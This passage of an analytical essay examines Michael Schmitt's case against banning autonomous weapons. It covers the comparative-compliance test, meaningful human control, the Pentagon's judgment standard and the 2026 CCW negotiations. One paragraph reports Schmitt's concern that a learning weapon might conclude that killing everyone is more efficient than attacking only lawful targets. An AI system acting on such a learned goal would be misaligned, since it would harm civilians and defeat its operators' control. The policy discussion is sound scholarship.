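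Trabucco and Heller call their own comparison impressionistic and want proper research instead. For each rule of humanitarian law, researchers would identify the mental tasks it requires, measure how well soldiers and machines perform them now, and estimate how far each could improve. This would show whether soldiers or machines are more likely to obey the rule in a given situation. The duty to take precautions, on which Schmitt also relies, would then require an army that owned autonomous weapons to use them where they protected civilians better.

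Heller defended this approach against three critics in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). His test is whether an autonomous weapon can comply with the law in a given situation at least as well as human soldiers, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. He expects machines to pass the test fairly soon in some air and naval combat, but perhaps never in close urban combat.

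The critic Marta Bo objected that there are no good statistics on human targeting errors to compare machines with, and that a weapon's accuracy on test data does not predict how it will perform in a new war. Heller answered that psychologists have found ways to study decisions under stress, and that training cannot prepare soldiers for every situation either. An army can put a machine through far more exercises than a soldier, and no exercise can reproduce a soldier's fear of death. This is a fair reply about training, but it does not supply the missing data. Unlike a frightened soldier's mistake, a software error may also be repeated by every copy of the weapon.

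Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, question whether such side-by-side comparisons are useful. Heller quotes them as holding that machines' lack of any conception of the value of life matters morally. He asks why anyone should prefer human soldiers if machines would kill fewer civilians, and promises to join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines turn out never to comply better. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* rejects direct comparison for the more practical reason that a weapon's reliability depends on who uses it and in what circumstances.

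Bo also argued that armies mostly combine people and machines instead of replacing one with the other, so the two should be tested together. The *Vincennes* and Patriot cases support this. Heller accepts that people may trust a machine too much, as the Patriot operators did, but adds that they may also trust it too little. He would keep people in the loop only where the weapons cannot be trusted, but that is difficult to know before a weapon fires.

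Heller's test does not support the total ban that campaigners want, but it is also a problem for Schmitt. It would forbid a state to use an autonomous weapon until the state had shown that the weapon was at least as good as its soldiers. The law as Schmitt describes it contains no general requirement for such proof. Heller does not explain who would check the state's evidence, which matters if legal reviews remain secret.

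### Whether a ban is premature

Schmitt thought timing was perhaps the most glaring weakness of the call for a ban. "No such weapons have even left the drawing board," he wrote, and nobody could yet say whether they would be better or worse for civilians.

The first part of this was doubtful even in 2013. Since the 1990s, Israel had been exporting the Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft that circles over an area and dives into an enemy radar when it detects one. Schmitt might have called the Harpy semi-autonomous, since he used that word for weapons that attack a category of targets selected by a person. But by that standard, the weapon in his example, which a commander sends to hunt for tanks, would also be semi-autonomous.

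Trabucco and Heller cite reports that by 2022 both sides in Ukraine had deployed drones with fully autonomous functions. The Russian Lancet could circle over an area and strike a preselected target without human help. The Ukrainian Punisher, guided by a smaller reconnaissance drone, had hit fuel and ammunition stores. People normally supervised both drones, and Trabucco and Heller could not establish whether either had ever attacked fully autonomously.

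In 2025 Heller named Ukraine as a state that uses autonomous weapons in place of soldiers. His evidence is a *New York Times* report from July 2024 about a demonstration in which a quadcopter locked onto the man who runs the company that made it, then followed him by camera without a pilot. If a person chooses the target and the drone only pursues it, the drone resembles a fire-and-forget missile. The demonstration shows that the technology has been built, but not that machines are choosing whom to kill.

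Evidence about civilians is weaker still. Heller's reply cites statistics on soldiers' errors but no count of civilians that autonomous weapons have harmed or spared. He is concerned about Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used to generate lists of recommended targets, but neither system carries out attacks. *Programmed to Obey*, a law review article published in November 2025, takes no side in the "ongoing debate" over whether autonomous weapons can outperform humans.

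Schmitt's second point has held up better than his first, but uncertainty does not clearly favour waiting. Human Rights Watch invokes the precautionary principle, which governments adopted for environmental harm in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention when serious or irreversible damage threatens. Human Rights Watch also argues that governments rarely give up a weapon once they have invested in it, and that civilians would suffer while armies discovered its faults. Schmitt would reply that civilians may also suffer if a ban stops a safer weapon from being developed. States can repeal a ban if the evidence changes, but they can also abandon a policy of waiting, at least until the weapons have spread.

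The two sides also disagree about the one recent precedent. In 1995 the parties to the CCW, the UN convention on conventional weapons, banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before any army had deployed them. Schmitt thought this showed little, because lasers that blind temporarily can generally do the same military job, so states gave up almost nothing. Human Rights Watch stresses that states adopted the ban without agreeing that the lasers were already unlawful. This is also a good reply to the charge that a ban must be either redundant or too broad. But the laser protocol prohibits only use and transfer. A ban on developing and producing autonomous weapons would go further and, if Schmitt and Thurnher are right about the weapons' military advantages, would require states to give up much more.

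The precedent also fits less well as armies field more autonomous weapons, because a treaty on weapons already in use would no longer be preemptive. It would be more like the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which states adopted after those weapons had killed and maimed civilians for decades.

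## Schmitt's position and the UN talks on human control

In the UN talks, the argument over a ban gradually shifted to how much control people must keep when a weapon picks its own targets. The best-known standard is meaningful human control. In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit its prominence to Article 36, the British group that had suggested a ban in 2012. From 2013, Article 36 published papers arguing that international law should require such control over each attack. States were immediately interested in the standard, as they had not been in the call for a preemptive ban. Part of the appeal was probably that a government could endorse the phrase without saying which weapons it would give up.

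Supporters of "meaningful human control" define the phrase in different ways. Most want the user to understand the weapon well enough to predict what it will attack, and want someone to limit its targets and where and how long it searches. They also want people to be able to stop it. Roff and Moyes (2016) developed the concept in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, written for a CCW meeting of experts that April.

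Understanding may be the hardest of these to achieve. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS*, many of the scientists and engineers at a May 2025 symposium acknowledged that they did not yet fully understand how future autonomous weapons would reach lethal decisions. A commander is unlikely to understand these weapons better than they do.

The ability to intervene is more disputed. Some campaigners take meaningful human control to allow only semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets a person selects, so their standard would in practice ban autonomous weapons. Others accept more autonomy. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook agrees with Schmitt that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful, but would add meaningful human control to the existing standards because these weapons differ so fundamentally from all earlier ones. One can therefore support meaningful human control without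 accepting Human Rights Watch's reading of existing law.

### Judgment and control

The Pentagon's policy refers to human "judgment" rather than "control". Under Directive 3000.09, the 2012 policy from which Schmitt took his definition, commanders and operators must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Washington think tank CNAS points out in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that some readers wrongly take this to mean that a person must supervise the whole attack. The directive sets broad policies and a procedure through which senior officials approve or reject new uses of autonomy.

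The 2012 version set default limits, which Schmitt quoted in his February article. Without special approval, the armed forces could use human-supervised weapons only to defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and the weapons could not select people as targets. Unsupervised weapons could use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

A person can exercise judgment over the use of a weapon without keeping control of it. For example, a commander who studies the ground, sets the limits and launches the weapon has exercised judgment, even if nobody can stop the weapon afterwards. Schmitt's argument requires only judgment, while many supporters of meaningful human control want control as well.

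The Pentagon reissued the directive on 25 January 2023 and kept the human-judgment standard. The passage on supervised weapons that Heller (2023) quotes now uses "operator" instead of "human operator", but the definition still covers weapons that select and attack targets while an operator can override them.

It is unclear whether the standard still applies. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported in March that a Pentagon memo on AI, issued in January, had "apparently removed" the requirement and prioritized faster adoption of AI. A memo that omits a requirement does not necessarily cancel the directive containing it, but if Human Rights Watch is right, the Pentagon has dropped one of the safeguards that Schmitt cited in 2013 as evidence of American care.

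### What Schmitt wrote in 2015

In May 2013 Schmitt and Thurnher concluded that people are never really "out of the loop", because they decide where to send a weapon and which limits to program into it. They said this would hold "absent dramatic improvements in artificial intelligence".

Schmitt returned to the subject in August 2015, after Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". In *Regulating autonomous weapons might be smarter than banning them*, a post for the legal blog Just Security, Schmitt (2015) found the letter's logic "viscerally appealing" but still thought it too early to decide on a ban. Much of the post repeats his 2013 case, but in several places he changed his position or conceded more.

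Schmitt later gave Israel's Harpy as his example of an autonomous weapon, which undercuts his 2013 claim that no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage.

By 2015 he was also concerned that very advanced learning systems might learn the wrong lesson, though in February 2013 he had dismissed the idea of robots "taking on a life of their own" as a Hollywood invention. He had asked an expert whether a weapon could eventually learn that killing everyone was more efficient than attacking only lawful targets. The expert said this would certainly not happen in the immediately foreseeable future, but could not absolutely rule it out later. Schmitt wrote that the reply "causes me great pause".

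Schmitt wrote that he did not necessarily oppose a ban "at some later date", and conceded that states could wait too long to adopt one. States had banned chemical weapons despite their military usefulness, and blinding lasers because they shocked the collective conscience. "Such rationales have merit," he wrote. In 2013 he had treated the laser ban as a weak precedent because states gave up so little by accepting it. If shock to the conscience can justify a treaty, then showing that existing law covers autonomous weapons does not defeat the case for banning them. Schmitt's remaining, narrower objection was that any near-term ban should not rest mainly on humanitarian law.

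For the time being, Schmitt preferred regulation, including by treaty. The CCW's rules on landmines limit how long some mines stay active, whereas the Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel mines altogether. Another CCW protocol restricts the use of incendiary weapons where civilians are concentrated. Schmitt suggested that states could likewise prohibit autonomous weapons in cities or limit their sale. Human Rights Watch rejects such partial limits, but they would go beyond the rules Schmitt had called sufficient two years earlier.

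Schmitt also said that a weapon would arguably be under meaningful human control if its operators could easily recall it, if they had programmed narrow limits on what it could attack, or if its designers had carefully controlled how and how much it learned. Because he listed these as alternatives, a weapon that nobody can recall might still qualify.

### One weapon under three standards

Suppose a commander wants to destroy mobile missile launchers hidden in 60 square miles of thinly populated country. An autonomous weapon flies there, searches for an hour and attacks any vehicle that matches a launcher in its target library.

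The United States developed a similar weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, after the 1991 Gulf War. According to CNAS, it could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles. It did well in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially if the weapon searched a larger area or flew for longer. A data link would have let operators intervene, but it would have raised the cost and given an enemy something to attack.

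Schmitt, the Pentagon and the campaigners did not write their standards for this example, so their answers here are inferences from their general positions. All would object if the commander did not know what else the weapon might mistake for a launcher, or had set no limit on where and how long it searched. Most would probably accept the weapon's use over empty desert if an operator watched through its camera and could call off each attack.

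The positions differ when the communications link fails. If an enemy jams it after twenty minutes, a strict view of meaningful human control requires the weapon to break off, because nobody can stop it any more. The directive, as CNAS describes it, requires a weapon to finish its attacks within the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. With forty minutes left, this weapon could continue, provided that senior officials had approved a weapon that works this way. Schmitt, who regards the limits set at launch as the human control, would also let it continue if those limits were still reasonable.

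The number of launchers also matters, because if there are six in the area, the weapon may strike six times after one human decision. Article 36 wants control over each attack, so it would have to decide whether the launch or each strike counts as the attack. Schmitt's account does not require a separate human decision for each strike, as long as the commander could judge the likely harm beforehand.

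Schmitt and supporters of meaningful human control disagree less as a weapon's search gets longer. Schmitt warned in Just Security that a weapon becomes less reliable at meeting the proportionality rule as it flies for longer and ranges farther. He made an exception for weapons programmed to attack only when little or no civilian harm is expected. If a commander let a weapon search for a week near villages, Schmitt might well call that use unlawful. Supporters of meaningful human control would want a treaty to prohibit it beforehand rather than leave the decision to the commander.

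Most current uses are easier cases. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) reported in March that armies generally use autonomous weapons where there are no civilians, against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, and often under supervision. But it also warned of a trend towards looser limits on locations and targets, and Schmitt's defence of the launch decision depends on those limits.

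### From a ban to a duty of control

In 2019, the parties to the CCW reaffirmed that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025). They also adopted eleven guiding principles and agreed that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of force "must be retained". Schmitt had argued much the same in 2013, but this does not show that he influenced any government. Human Rights Watch had also based its case on humanitarian law. Human responsibility does not guarantee human control, since a state can hold a commander responsible for a strike that nobody was able to stop.

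Most major military powers went on to oppose new rules. According to *Autonomous Weapons*, a law review article that itself argues for relying on existing law, they considered humanitarian law sufficient and argued that greater autonomy might spare civilians. Schmitt had made both arguments. In 2023 the United States and several allies proposed their own draft articles, based on existing humanitarian law. These would set out what the law already requires of autonomous weapons, without a general ban.

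UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further in 2023, proposing a binding treaty by 2026 that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate all the rest, according to *Autonomous Deadly Weapons*. The ban would cover weapons that no person controls or oversees "and which cannot be used in compliance with" humanitarian law. If "and" means that a weapon must meet both conditions, the treaty would ban only weapons that nobody can use lawfully anyway, and Schmitt could call that part redundant. If either condition is enough, the ban would also cover weapons that can be used lawfully but lack human control, and he would call that too broad.

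In April 2026 the chair of the CCW's expert group used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". In the passage quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), such judgement and control is necessary to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. Schmitt could accept control as a means of obeying the law more easily than a rule requiring control for its own sake, although "context-appropriate" leaves open whether a human decision at launch is enough. In September the group adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes as heavily watered down.

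The campaigners' demand changed too. According to *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 with a call to ban fully autonomous weapons. The coalition, now named Stop Killer Robots, calls for "new international law to ensure human control over force". Its November 2026 tally of governments' positions, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counted support for a binding instrument, which need not be a total ban. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer writes that people commonly expect the new law to require meaningful human control rather than prohibit a category of weapons.

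Schmitt's argument that a ban must be either redundant or too broad has less force against a duty to keep weapons under human control. Armies could keep autonomous weapons that they control, and the duty would add to existing law wherever that law does not require control. He could still object to a rule that every weapon must have a working link to an operator. If the link were jammed, an army might have to replace the autonomous weapon with a less accurate one that kills more civilians.

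### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. On the third day, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control.

Most governments wanted binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 midway through the week, and a Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) puts the number at nearly 100. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its members. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of *Guardian* reporting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand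 and Panama led a push to finish within one year.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, followed the changes to the text. By Thursday evening states had put all the operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". Under another disputed sentence, the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary", which is close to the view that the existing rules are basically enough.

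On Friday and into the night, supporters of a treaty gave up one element after another. Instead of a protocol, they accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. The sessions were closed, so some of this account relies on what delegates said in the corridors.

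The American role in the outcome is less well documented. Swissinfo names the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Løvold writes that the United States and Russia together gradually weakened the text, but the objections to particular words that he reports from the last night came from Russia.

In the end, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years and left its legal force open. Because the process requires consensus, any one state can still prevent the instrument from becoming binding. Conference president Julien Thöni said the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The New Indian Express. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired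 the talks, called the mandate a significant step forward, while Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing".

### The 2013 forecast

Schmitt and Thurnher had thought it "improbable that any state would seriously consider banning" autonomous weapons until people better understood their dangers and their military value. They also thought an international consensus on prohibition "highly implausible".

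The first prediction failed quickly. Schmitt and Thurnher had doubted that even one state would seriously consider a ban, but Pakistan called for one in May 2013, the month their article appeared. The 98 states of 2026 are weaker evidence against the prediction, because a government can support a binding instrument without wanting to prohibit every autonomous weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher could answer that Pakistan was not among the leading developers of such weapons and had little to lose. In 2015 Schmitt made a narrower claim. He doubted that "States that actually go to war" would agree to a ban soon, or that "the States that matter" would join one. The conduct of Russia and the United States fits that claim much better.

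The second prediction has held for thirteen years. It was the safer one, because the CCW's rules let a single government block a decision that all the others support. Schmitt and Thurnher reasoned that states weigh humanitarian concerns against military need and would not give up a promising weapon. This describes the objectors in Geneva fairly well, but most governments weighed the two differently and were ready to negotiate binding rules.

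States can make a treaty without consensus in the CCW. Those that wanted to ban landmines made theirs outside it, without Russia or the United States, and Løvold argues that supporters of rules on autonomous weapons will now have to work outside the CCW too. They could probably get a treaty that way, but it would not include the countries whose weapons worry them most.
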